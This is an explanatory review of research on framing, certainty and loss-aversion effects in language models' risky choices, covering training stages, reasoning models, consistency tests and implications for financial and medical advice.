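Binz and Schulz's 2022 experiment on GPT-3 comes closest to this design and included all four problems in the grid. GPT-3 had the same majority preference in both gain problems but reversed it between the two loss problems. If its answers to the two problems in each pair were matched at random, they would agree about 62% of the time for gains and 45% for losses. This asymmetry of +17 points is the opposite of what the STEER scores suggest. The result shows that a model can be more consistent about gains, but it can't establish a general rule because it comes from a single item with famous numbers, given to a model that was obsolete long before 2026.

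Models also seem to be more consistent when a choice is worded as a gain than as a loss. In Chandramouli and Gernand's November 2026 card study, the share of safe choices across the six models and all the card limits stayed between 83% and 100% under gain wording, but ranged from 5% to 97% under loss wording.

However, the outcomes in that study were the same under both wordings, so it doesn't show how models treat real losses. Its shares are also pooled over four scenarios. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 38% of the time under loss wording without cards, which could mean that its answers varied within every scenario or that it answered consistently within each scenario but differently across them. Choices were also not always more evenly split under loss wording. Without cards, Llama 4 Maverick gambled in 95% of runs under loss wording and chose the safe option in 84% under gain wording. The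 advice benchmark in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* has a similar limit, because its main measure compares answers between the two wordings, not the consistency of answers within each.

### Newer models

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published scores on STEER's certainty and reflection elements for any model released in 2025 or 2026. The obvious successor, *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), lists 58 elements that mostly concern supply and demand. It keeps the elements on the basic axioms of utility, but its list of modules has no group for biases under uncertainty. Raman, Lundy and colleagues tested 27 models, from Llama-2 7B to OpenAI's o1-preview, on some of these elements. The o1-preview model, which reasons before it answers, did best on every element they tested.

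Two other projects come closer. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) used about 600,000 STEER questions in 48 categories, including psychological biases, as its main benchmark of economic reasoning. The abstract of an April 2025 talk on the work of Raman and colleagues described an experiment with 28 models and a combined list of 124 elements, but gave no scores. Someone might be able to separate the two elements in either dataset, but that would repeat the original comparison and its problems.

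Running the four-question design on current models would require one change, raising the smaller amount from 3,000 to 3,200. With 3,000, a reasoning model that calculates expected values will take the 4,000 gamble in both gain problems and the option with the 3,000 loss in both loss problems, so it will be consistent every time and the asymmetry will be zero. With 3,200, the two options have equal expected values in all four problems, so the model has to choose on some other basis.

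## Where the patterns come from in training

When two options have the same expected value, arithmetic can't settle the choice, so a model's answer depends on tendencies it learned in training. Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests with suitable answers. Preference training rewards answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate more highly. Reasoning models also learn to write out long working before they answer, with rewards for correct solutions to problems in mathematics and similar subjects. Any of these stages could introduce or remove a certainty, reflection or framing effect.

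### Copying what people do

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of human choices, including decades of research on prospect theory. A model could learn the human pattern from these descriptions without having anything like a dislike of losses. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy such descriptions.

Their first experiment used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. The prompt included the claim that people nevertheless prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, along with three similar examples. The model then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas at even odds and a safe amount of one currency. When the safe amount was 10, people's supposed preference influenced the model's choice in 37.5% of sessions. When it was 5, so that following the preference halved the expected value,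 the figure fell to 17.0%.

In the second experiment, the prompt said that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The currencies are worth the same, so anyone would prefer the larger amount, and the examples reveal no preference for Tenits. The models favoured Tenits anyway. The effect was 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 or 0.82 in the first experiment (the paper gives both figures). In its explanations, GPT-4o always inferred that people liked Tenits better. A human reader might well have drawn the same conclusion, because the prompt also said of the two currencies that people "tend to treat them differently", and people preferred the Tenits in every example.

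The third experiment concerned loss aversion. The models read invented results from a study in which people could accept or refuse a coin toss that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. The models then made the same decisions. When the people in the study were loss averse, Qwen's average loss aversion was 1.74, and when they were keen to gamble, it was about 0.93. GPT-4o's average changed less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. Changing the study's size from 43 participants to 10,583 made almost no difference.

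Finally, the models read the abstract of a real meta-analysis of loss aversion before making these decisions.

| What the model read | Loss aversion reported for people | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reporting strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting hardly any | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o's loss aversion score was 1.09 with no abstract. It was 1.52 after the model read the full paper reporting strong loss aversion and 1.08 after it read the other paper in full. Yechiam and Tarabeih stress that the paper reporting strong loss aversion made the models more biased, even though it describes loss aversion as a bias.

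The score is the average of two ratios, the $6 gain divided by the largest loss accepted and the $6 gain divided by the smallest loss refused. A model that risks $5 but refuses to risk $6 scores 1.1, and one that risks $3 but not $4 scores 1.75. GPT-4o's 1.09 without an abstract is therefore about what a risk-neutral chooser would score if it turned down the even bet, so it isn't evidence of loss aversion. The rise to 1.79 is a real change, because at that score the model refuses bets with a clearly positive expected value.

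The last experiment's prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below", so a model that answered like the people in the abstract may simply have been following that instruction. This makes the experiment weaker evidence of copying than the invented study.

All four experiments changed only the prompt, not the models' training. They make it plausible that pretraining on similar text has a similar effect, but testing this directly would require training one model with the research on loss aversion and another without it. The experiments also suggest that copying matters most when expected value gives no reason to accept or refuse a bet. When GPT-4o judged all the coin tosses together instead of one after another, the human results influenced it only on the even bet.

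### What instruction tuning adds

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning on common-ratio problems close to the 1979 originals, with prizes from $2,400 to $5,000. Its certainty score is the share of safer choices when the safer option is certain, minus the share when neither option is certain. A positive score means that the model, like people, chooses the safer option more often when it is certain.

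| Model family | Pretrained only | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci, then DaVinci-002) | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| T5 11B (then Flan-T5) | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The tuned models always gave their most likely answer, so random sampling can't have produced these scores. But the increase for T5 was not statistically significant, and OpenAI never published everything that changed between DaVinci and DaVinci-002. That leaves Mistral as the only clear case, and its effect may have existed before tuning. When Itzhak and colleagues first showed the pretrained Mistral a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31. The examples contained no gambles, so the model could only have learned from them how to answer this type of question. Instruction tuning may have raised its score in much the same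 way. The other pretrained models' scores stayed near zero when they were given examples, so this explanation may not apply to them.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, later tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning in two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. After tuning, T5's certainty score had risen to 0.17, while OLMo's had fallen from 0.00 to −0.13. They trained each model on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then scored all the resulting models on 32 biases, including framing and loss aversion.

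Models had biases similar to those of models that shared their pretraining, rather than those of models tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data did not cause the biases. Most versions of OLMo kept a negative certainty score and most versions of T5 kept a positive one, whichever instruction data they were tuned on. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned also grouped by pretraining across the full set of biases.

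The grouping was loose, though. Sorting the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and sorting them by instruction data scored 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means perfectly separate clusters. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models. Some biases were also near zero with one random seed and much larger with another.

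Most likely, pretraining gives a model a tendency and tuning determines how strongly it shows. OLMo fits this account because its negative certainty score appeared only after tuning but mostly persisted when the tuning data changed. OLMo also shows that tuning doesn't always make a model more like people.

### Preference and safety training

The strongest sign that preference training matters comes from the GPT-3 family. DaVinci-003, which OpenAI had further trained on human feedback, had a certainty score of 0.67, while DaVinci-002 had 0.24. Any score above 0.5 means the majority choice must have switched from the safer option to the riskier one, so DaVinci-003 fails even the strong test when its answers are pooled. But GPT-4 was also trained on human feedback, and it scored 0.20 in a format where DaVinci-003 scored 0.43. The models differ in many other ways, so neither comparison isolates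 the effect of feedback.

The developers of the Olmo 3 models released versions from each stage of training. Ge and colleagues tested the models after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and after reinforcement learning. They found no systematic effect of the last two stages and suggested that supervised fine-tuning creates the difference between conversational and reasoning models.

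Their results for questions that list past payoffs don't entirely support this. When those questions involved gains, training on pairs of answers raised the fitted decisiveness of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 22 to 1,000, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. The 32-billion-parameter version rose from 418 to 1,000. Preference training may therefore make a reasoning model's choices follow its preferences more reliably, even if it doesn't change those preferences.

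None of these comparisons separates safety training from the rest of preference training, so they can't show whether learning to refuse harmful requests makes a model more cautious with money. Training as an assistant might affect choices in other ways. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B set a lower price for selling an object than for buying it, the opposite of the usual human pattern. The researchers suggest that training to be helpful may have taught it to price things fairly instead of in its own interest. The paper also prints Qwen3-8B's working on a choice between $20 and $30. The model wrote that, as an AI, it has no preferences and can't receive money, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then chose the $30. The example shows that a model's answer can contradict the working before it, though one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

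### Reasoning training

Ge and colleagues made the broadest comparison of conversational and reasoning models. They tested 20 models, of which seven were commercial, seven were open and six were intermediate versions of Olmo 3. They measured how closely each model's choice shares tracked those of the other models, of the 360 human participants, and of a risk-neutral chooser.

The commercial models formed two clusters. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all reason before answering, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the risk-neutral chooser. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations with it below 0.5. Correlations were above 0.8 within each cluster and typically 0.6 or less between clusters.

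Neither cluster closely resembled the human participants. Among the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with them, at 0.42. The participants' correlation with the risk-neutral chooser was only 0.14, probably because the questions came from problems on which people are known to depart from expected value.

Comparing pairs of open models from the same family helps show what reasoning training changes. The table gives the fitted decisiveness for questions with stated odds, on a scale from 0.01 to 1,000.

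| Model pair (conversational / reasoning) | Conversational model, gains | Conversational model, losses | Reasoning model, gains | Reasoning model, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct / Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct / Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 56 | 0.01 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct / Olmo-3-7B-Think | 215 | 121 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In each pair, the reasoning model was far more decisive. Both conversational Qwen models had the minimum value for losses, so their choices between losses are equivalent to coin tosses under the fitted curves. The human participants also had the minimum for losses, and 96 for gains, but their minimum may reflect disagreement between people.

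The fitted exponents and weighting parameters are much less informative. GPT-5.1's are 0.87 and 0.81, which suggest mild caution about gains and too much weight on small probabilities. Olmo-3-7B-Think's are 1.33 and 1.16, which suggest the opposite. But both sets of values predict the same choices as risk neutrality in all three lottery pairs the study used. GPT-5.1's published values also lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals. Three pairs can show that a model follows expected value on those questions, but they are too few to recover the shape of its value and weighting curves.

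### Order, explanations and past payoffs

The order of the options strongly influenced only the conversational models and had little effect on the human participants. Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models resist gain/loss framing. Their loss questions change the outcomes, so this result means that the reasoning models reversed their choices when the signs changed, as a risk-neutral chooser would.

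Requests for an explanation had less uniform effects. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like most conversational models, moving towards the risk-neutral answer when asked for a one-sentence explanation and partly back when asked for a mathematical one. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed only when asked for a mathematical explanation. Unlike the other conversational models, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the risk-neutral answer with both kinds of explanation. The study didn't control whether the models explained themselves before or after choosing, so it can't show whether the explanations influenced the choices or merely justified them.

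Replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs made a larger difference. Every commercial model became less like the risk-neutral chooser and more like people. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, more noticeable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and large for most of the conversational models and nearly all the open reasoning models. A list of payoffs includes no probability to multiply, so a model has to estimate one first. Frontier models usually did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, which suggests that the length of the list wasn't the problem. People, by contrast, came closer to the risk-neutral choices when they saw past payoffs.

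These lists make up 288 of the 324 questions per model, so they dominate the overall correlations. But the two clusters also appear when the odds are stated, and changing the prompt's opening words did not remove them.

### Trained to reason, or reasoning at the time?

Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference between the clusters, but their Olmo 3 pair complicates that conclusion. According to their appendix, the developers built the first version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from the first version of Olmo-3-7B-Think. The Instruct model had therefore been through reasoning training, yet it still clustered with the conversational models. Later training may have erased what it had learned, or a model may need to work through the question when it answers, whatever its training.

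*Sparks of Rationality* supports the second explanation, since models in it followed the axioms more often with thinking turned on. In that mode, Qwen3-4B switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. It showed little probability distortion or loss aversion. Reasoning training presumably makes a model's working more accurate, but the benefit seems to depend on the model doing that working before it answers.

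Even then, the model's choice depends on whose preferences it applies. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the expected values. When told to pretend to be angry, it sometimes gambled at a lower expected value. In both cases, its written reasoning was calm in tone and treated the emotion as part of the instructions for how to answer. Reasoning may therefore do little to prevent the kind of copying that Yechiam and Tarabeih found, because a model can reason carefully about what a fearful or loss-averse person would do.

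### When better models give more human answers

An earlier study seems to contradict the idea that models become more rational as they improve. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin gave 12 models from 2022 to 2024 six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, such as how to update a probability. They ran each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5 and classified each response as rational, human-like or other.

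On the belief questions, newer models gave rational responses 41 percentage points more often than older ones. On the preference questions, they gave rational responses 23 points less often and human-like ones 27 points more often. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same directions, although their increase in human-like preferences was not statistically significant.

The table shows how often the four most advanced models gave the human-like response to each preference question.

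| Pattern tested | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe with gains, gambling with losses, for the same final wealth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Overweighting tiny probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging combined choices one at a time | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
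| Favouring immediate rewards | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Only the first three rows concern prospect theory, and they don't show a general move towards human behaviour. No model was human-like on tiny probabilities, and GPT-4 was human-like on only one of the three. There are only six questions, so one or two can change the average a good deal. The first row is still a serious result, because three of the four models switched every time on the 1979 problem, in which a bonus makes the final amounts identical.

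The researchers suspect that human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve beliefs. Textbooks in the training data could also produce both trends. A textbook usually gives the correct answer to a probability question, but for a preference question it reports what most people chose. A model that had learned both well would answer belief questions rationally and preference questions as most people do. The questions came from famous experiments, so the models may well have memorised them.

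To go beyond famous questions, the researchers also showed six of the models charts of share prices and asked how much to invest. They report that larger models responded more to visually striking price movements, as people do. But on their main measure, only the larger Claude model clearly invested more in shares with such movements. The larger GPT and Gemini models showed a response close to zero, while their smaller versions showed a more negative one, so this is weak evidence that larger models share the human preference.

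### Prompts meant to remove the biases

The same researchers tried to make the models more rational by changing the prompt. Asking a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational responses by 4.3 points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs. Asking it to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share on preferences by 3.9 points.

The researchers also tested two longer versions of the rational investor instruction on the three prospect theory questions. One added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which brought no further improvement. The other added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings and an instruction to avoid the mistakes described in it. Compared with the rational investor instruction alone, this second prompt lowered the share of rational responses by about 29 points and raised the share of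 human-like ones by about 20.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* attributes the damage to information overload, but the four-step procedure also added a lot of text without doing similar damage. Copying explains the difference better, because only the summary described how people choose. It also fits Yechiam and Tarabeih's finding that models can adopt a bias from a text that criticises it. Including a list of human biases to avoid in a financial assistant's instructions may therefore be worse than leaving it out.

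### Generation, reasoning or task?

The age of the models can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because Ge and colleagues found conversational and reasoning models of the same generation in different clusters. Among the open models they tested, larger ones tended to be closer both to people and to the risk-neutral chooser, so a model can become more human-like in one respect and more rational in another.

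Whether a model reasons before answering explains more of the patterns. None of the 12 models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* was a reasoning model, and the required answer format put the choice before the explanation, so the models could not write out any working before choosing.

The questions also differ in whether expected value favors one option. It does in all three pairs that Ge and colleagues used, so a model can choose by calculating. In the 1979 bonus problem, the options have equal expected values, so a remembered human pattern could determine the choice. This difference matters even within a single model. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely when the odds were known, but it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones when the researchers had matched the expected values. Newer models have similar trouble when expected values are equal. This was true of the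 main pairs of gambles in the 2026 preference reversal experiment, and many choices and prices still conflicted at the highest reasoning settings.

Reasoning and the type of question therefore probably both contribute to the disagreement. Researchers could separate their effects by giving one model the bonus problem with thinking on and off, using new amounts and both equal and unequal expected values. They would need to include current models, because none of the studies compared here covers GPT-6 or its contemporaries.

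Many requests for advice are more like a choice between equally good options than a question with a calculable answer. This may be why GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed their advice when the wording changed, even though they reason before they reply. The prompts seldom gave them enough information to calculate an expected value.

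## What inconsistency means for trusting a model's judgement

Someone who asks a model about a treatment or a legal settlement words the question one way and reads one answer, so they can't tell whether another wording would have changed it. On the advice benchmark FrameBench-HPS, rewording the question changed the recommendation in about a third of cases.

The person who relies on a model's advice often doesn't write the prompt. A company that uses a model on its website chooses whether the prompt describes an option as preserving $200,000 or losing $400,000. In the lotteries of Chandramouli and Gernand, loss wording lowered the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points when the models had no further information. A firm that earns more from risky products could use loss wording to tilt the model's advice towards them without stating anything false, and checking the facts in the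 prompt wouldn't expose it.

Testing a model on gains also reveals little about how it handles losses. GPT-3, for example, was consistent on the classic gain problems but not on the matching loss problems. A bank that had tested it only on savings products would have had no warning that its advice on debts might be inconsistent.

### Two defensible choices that lose money together

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make both:

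- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

In the first decision, 84% of people took the sure gain, and in the second, 87% took the gamble. Most people (73%) made both of these choices, and only 3% made the opposite two.

| Combination | Result with 25% probability | Result with 75% probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
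| Sure gain of $240, gamble on the loss | Gain of $240 | Loss of $760 | −$510 |
| Gamble on the gain, sure loss of $750 | Gain of $250 | Loss of $750 | −$500 |

The popular combination is $10 worse at the same odds, so no attitude to risk can justify choosing it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A version with real payoffs produced a pattern similar to the original.

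Neither of the two popular choices is a mistake by itself. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) accepts that people are entitled to their own values, including caution about gains and a willingness to gamble to avoid losses. People end up worse off because they apply those values to one decision at a time.

A chooser can lose money this way without showing a reflection effect. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that almost anyone who judges decisions separately will choose a dominated combination, meaning one that pays less than another available combination at the same odds, in some simple pair of decisions. The exception is someone whose attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much money they already have. This includes risk-neutral choosers, because taking the higher expected value each time also gives the highest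 expected total. In a laboratory experiment with real stakes, 28% of participants chose a dominated combination.

A chatbot often has to judge decisions separately. If a user asks about an investment in one conversation and a debt in another, the model can't add the outcomes together. Three of the four most advanced models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* also failed, in most or all runs, to combine choices that they saw together. A $10 loss from this mistake is small, but a firm that automates thousands of such decisions with one model could repeat it thousands of times.

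### Human advisers have the same faults

People show these effects too, so a model's failure on these tests doesn't establish that a person would give better advice. Kahneman and Tversky found framing effects as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones. The effects persisted even when the same people answered both versions of a problem within a few minutes.

The size of the effect still matters, and without information cards Chandramouli and Gernand's models had larger framing gaps than DeKay's human participants. Human advisers also differ, so someone who consults several may hear both sides. A model is likely to push everyone who gives it the same wording in the same direction, and asking it again doesn't provide an independent second opinion.

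Another reply is that a consistent model can still be wrong. A model that always picks the sure option passes the certainty and framing tests, yet it would turn down a 99% chance of $1 million for a sure $10. So passing doesn't prove that a model's judgement is good, but failing still shows a problem with it. If a model recommends surgery under one wording and advises against it under the other, at least one answer is wrong for the patient, whatever the patient wants.

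### Whose attitude to risk?

An adviser should sometimes give two people opposite advice about the same gamble. A retired couple living on their savings and a 25-year-old with a secure salary can reasonably want different things. A model that responds to such differences is consistent as long as it gives each client the same advice however the gamble is worded.

But an adviser can't follow the user's attitude by copying the user's reaction to each wording. When Kahneman and Tversky confronted people with their conflicting answers to the disease problem, many were puzzled. Even after rereading both versions, they wanted the safe option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as lives lost. They also wanted their answers to agree, and no adviser can satisfy all of those wishes.

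The model also has to infer the user's attitude to risk. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested whether two small open models could do this from a short description of a person. It used 400 invented people, half men and half women, with details such as age, job and hobbies. Llama 3 8B classified 94.5% of the women as risk averse but only 24.5% of the men. When it played each person and had $10 to invest, it put an average of $6.33 into shares as the men and $5.11 as the women.

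The difference disappeared when the model chose between lotteries and sure amounts. The fitted exponent for gains was 1.22 for both sexes, and loss aversion was 0.52 for the men and 0.49 for the women. An exponent above 1 suggests risk seeking, so the model's choices for the women leaned towards risk even though it had described nearly all of them as cautious. OLMo 2 7B's fitted values also barely differed between men and women.

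Liu and colleagues then trained the models to match the descriptions. They labelled each person as risk seeking, risk neutral or risk averse, and paired a statement that fitted the label with one that didn't. Training made the models more likely to produce the fitting statement relative to the other. They report that this significantly improved the match between the models' choices and the personas, especially on complex tasks.

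The weakness is in the labels, which came from the same classification question in which almost every woman was classed as risk averse. Average differences between men and women in human studies are a poor guide to any one client's attitude to risk. Training on such labels could teach a model to apply a stereotype more consistently. It would be better to base advice on what clients say about their circumstances and the losses they could bear.

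Researchers disagree about which standard a model should meet. STEER generally marks the risk-neutral answer as correct when the axioms don't settle a question, while Liu and colleagues want a model to reproduce the preferences of a particular kind of person. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) describes a third approach, in which Yamin and colleagues estimate a model's utility function from its choices and study how to steer it towards an objective the user specifies. He also notes that some authors reject rational choice theory as a foundation for language models.

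The third approach seems best for personal advice. A user can choose how much risk to take, and might side with Allais and reject the independence axiom. But a user would probably not want the advice to depend on whether the question was phrased in terms of success or failure.

### Checking a model against axioms

Andrews proposed a way to test and train models for consistency without deciding in advance which answers are correct. The method relies on representation theorems, which prove that a set of choices obeys certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective could explain them. A researcher generates problems, collects the model's answers and calculates a penalty from those answers alone, so no one has to label the data.

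The simplest of his three checks concerns probabilities. Suppose a model gives a treatment a 60% chance of working and, in reply to another question, a 50% chance of failing. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the treatment works and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it fails. Someone could sell it both tickets for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

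The penalty is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked:

L = max over stakes b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (Iᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and Iᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, a guaranteed 10 cents on two $1 stakes gives a penalty of 0.05. The penalty is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent with each other.

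The next check concerns how a model spends a budget. Suppose it has $10 each day. On Monday apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and it buys four apples and two loaves. On Tuesday the prices swap, and it buys two apples and four loaves. Each day it could have bought the other day's basket for $8, so its choices imply that each basket is better than the other. The penalty measures how far the budgets used in these comparisons would have to shrink before the contradiction disappeared. Here they would have to shrink by 20%, so the penalty is 0.2.

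The last check tests beliefs and preferences together. For each of several sets of prices, the model divides money between assets that each pay out in a different state of the world. The model passes if a single set of probabilities and a single utility curve that is never risk seeking could explain all its purchases. Andrews found no published study that applied such a test to a language model.

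The theorems give a stronger guarantee than a benchmark that examines a few selected properties, which can miss a contradiction elsewhere in the same data. If a model passes, some objective must explain all its answers, so no other test of those answers can show that it violated the chosen standard. Under the proposal, a researcher would test framing by describing each problem in several ways and putting all the answers in the same calculation, so that a change of preference caused by a paraphrase would count as a violation. The model should keep one role throughout, since a cautious pensioner and a bold trader may reasonably choose differently.

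A model that passes a consistency test under one wording may fail under another. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1, on average, for consistent spending in four areas, including risk. In another test from that year, ChatGPT-3.5 changed its answer to a disease problem when the wording changed. The spending test was easier to pass because it used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

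Andrews stresses that coherence isn't enough for good behaviour. A model can satisfy every axiom while holding absurd beliefs or pursuing a terrible goal, so he presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals. The choice of axioms also matters, because full expected utility theory rules out preferring known odds to unknown ones, a preference some people may want in a cautious adviser. The last check is limited as a test of prospect theory. Its payoffs are never negative, so it can't show how a model's choices between gains relate to its choices between losses.

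Consistency may still be a useful sign of accuracy. One study that Andrews cites found that models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate. In another, a model trained on how events turned out became more consistent in its forecasts, although the training didn't target consistency. Andrews hasn't yet tried his own penalties in training, so we don't know whether they would improve advice in ordinary conversation.

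### From one task to another

Testing a model's attitude to risk is more useful if the result applies beyond the test. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (July 2026), Sun, Min and colleagues compared three very different tasks: steering a drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and dividing money between investments. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed each task 100 times, and 100 people did the same tasks.

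In every trial, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which Sun and colleagues placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. They fitted a curve relating the decisions to the danger ratings. The curve's average height measures attitude to risk, and its slope measures how strongly the decision responds to perceived danger. Together, the two measures distinguish a model that takes risks from one that fails to detect them.

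Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Chance is unlikely to explain the agreement among the five, although leaving out a model after seeing the results can exaggerate agreement. Three random orderings of five models would all match about once in 14,400 attempts, or at most once in 2,400 if the researcher could choose which of six models to drop.

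The results suggest that the more cautious of two models in triage will probably also be the more cautious in investing, but they don't show how much either will invest. The slope didn't carry over between tasks. In the drone task, the model rated the danger after the flight, so the rating may partly reflect how the flight went. Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people did, so switching models may not help a client whose tolerance for risk is unusual.

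Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested six newer models at poker in the same month. Playing against copies of themselves, the models chose to enter between about 18% and about 45% of hands, and GPT-5.4 entered the most. Against a mixture of opponents, four models changed their play little, while GPT-5.4 became more aggressive and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already the most cautious, became more cautious.

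The researchers then raised the compulsory bets in three steps, making each hand more expensive. The share of hands Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by almost five percentage points per step, while Gemini's share hardly changed. Gemini's share also hardly changed when its own chips fell from 1,000 to 100. Rong and colleagues point out that a model can look stable because it is well calibrated or because it ignores relevant signs of risk.

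This study covers only one game, and how a model plays poker depends on its skill as well as its attitude to risk. GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands against mixed opponents, more than any other model, so some of its apparent boldness may have been good play. Neither July study compared gain wording with loss wording.

### Auctions, where one answer is right

Most tests of risky choice have no single correct answer, so it is hard to say whether a change of wording made a decision worse. A second-price auction does have a correct answer. Everyone submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who values an item at $30 should bid exactly $30, whatever their attitude to risk. Bidding less could lose them the item when they could have won it for under $30, bidding more could make them pay over $30, and neither can lower the price of winning.

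In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran such auctions in September with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Each auction had three bidders with values between $0 and $49. They described the payoffs in several ways while keeping the rules the same.

| Prompt | Average bid relative to true value |
|---|---|
| Standard rules | $2.67 below |
| Outcomes worded as gains | $2.51 below |
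| Starting money, with outcomes worded as losses | $3.44 below |
| Starting money, with the price taken from it | $3.40 below |
| Instruction to be risk averse | $4.71 below |

The loss wording seems to have made bids slightly worse. But when Zhu and colleagues measured the average size of the errors and corrected for the number of prompts they tried, none of the gain or loss wordings had a significant effect. The instruction to be risk averse did have a significant effect, though this result was weaker in a stricter check that treated each model as one observation. An instruction to seek risk had little effect on most models but led Claude 3.5 Haiku to overbid by an average of $8.40.

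These instructions show how following a client's attitude to risk can harm the client. Caution is no reason to bid less in this auction, so a model that lowers the bid when it is told "my client is careful" has applied the preference to a decision it shouldn't affect.

Explaining the consequences of a bid helped more than changing the frame. A prompt that described what happens if the bid wins and if it loses, and pointed out that the bid determines who wins but not the price, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.29. The models' written plans were a poor guide to whether their bids had improved. When another prompt asked them to consider the worst case for every bid, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids didn't improve detectably. A user who judges advice by how carefully the model discusses risk could be similarly misled.

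Newer models usually bid almost perfectly, with an average error of about three cents across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhu and colleagues then restated the same payment rule, telling each bidder that the "price to win" was the highest bid from anyone else. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70, often because it worked out the best bid for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. A recent model can therefore reason carefully and still give a worse answer because the description changed, although this isn't a gain-loss effect.

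### What a user or evaluator can do

The simplest precaution is to ask the question in both wordings, in separate conversations. Kahneman and Tversky recommended the same practice to people in 1984, because someone who feels confident in a choice might still choose differently under another frame. If the answers differ, the user can state both probabilities in one sentence and explain what success and failure would mean in practice. Stating both probabilities removed most of the changes in answers in FrameBench-HPS. Related financial decisions are best put in one conversation, with a request that the model add up the possible results before recommending anything.

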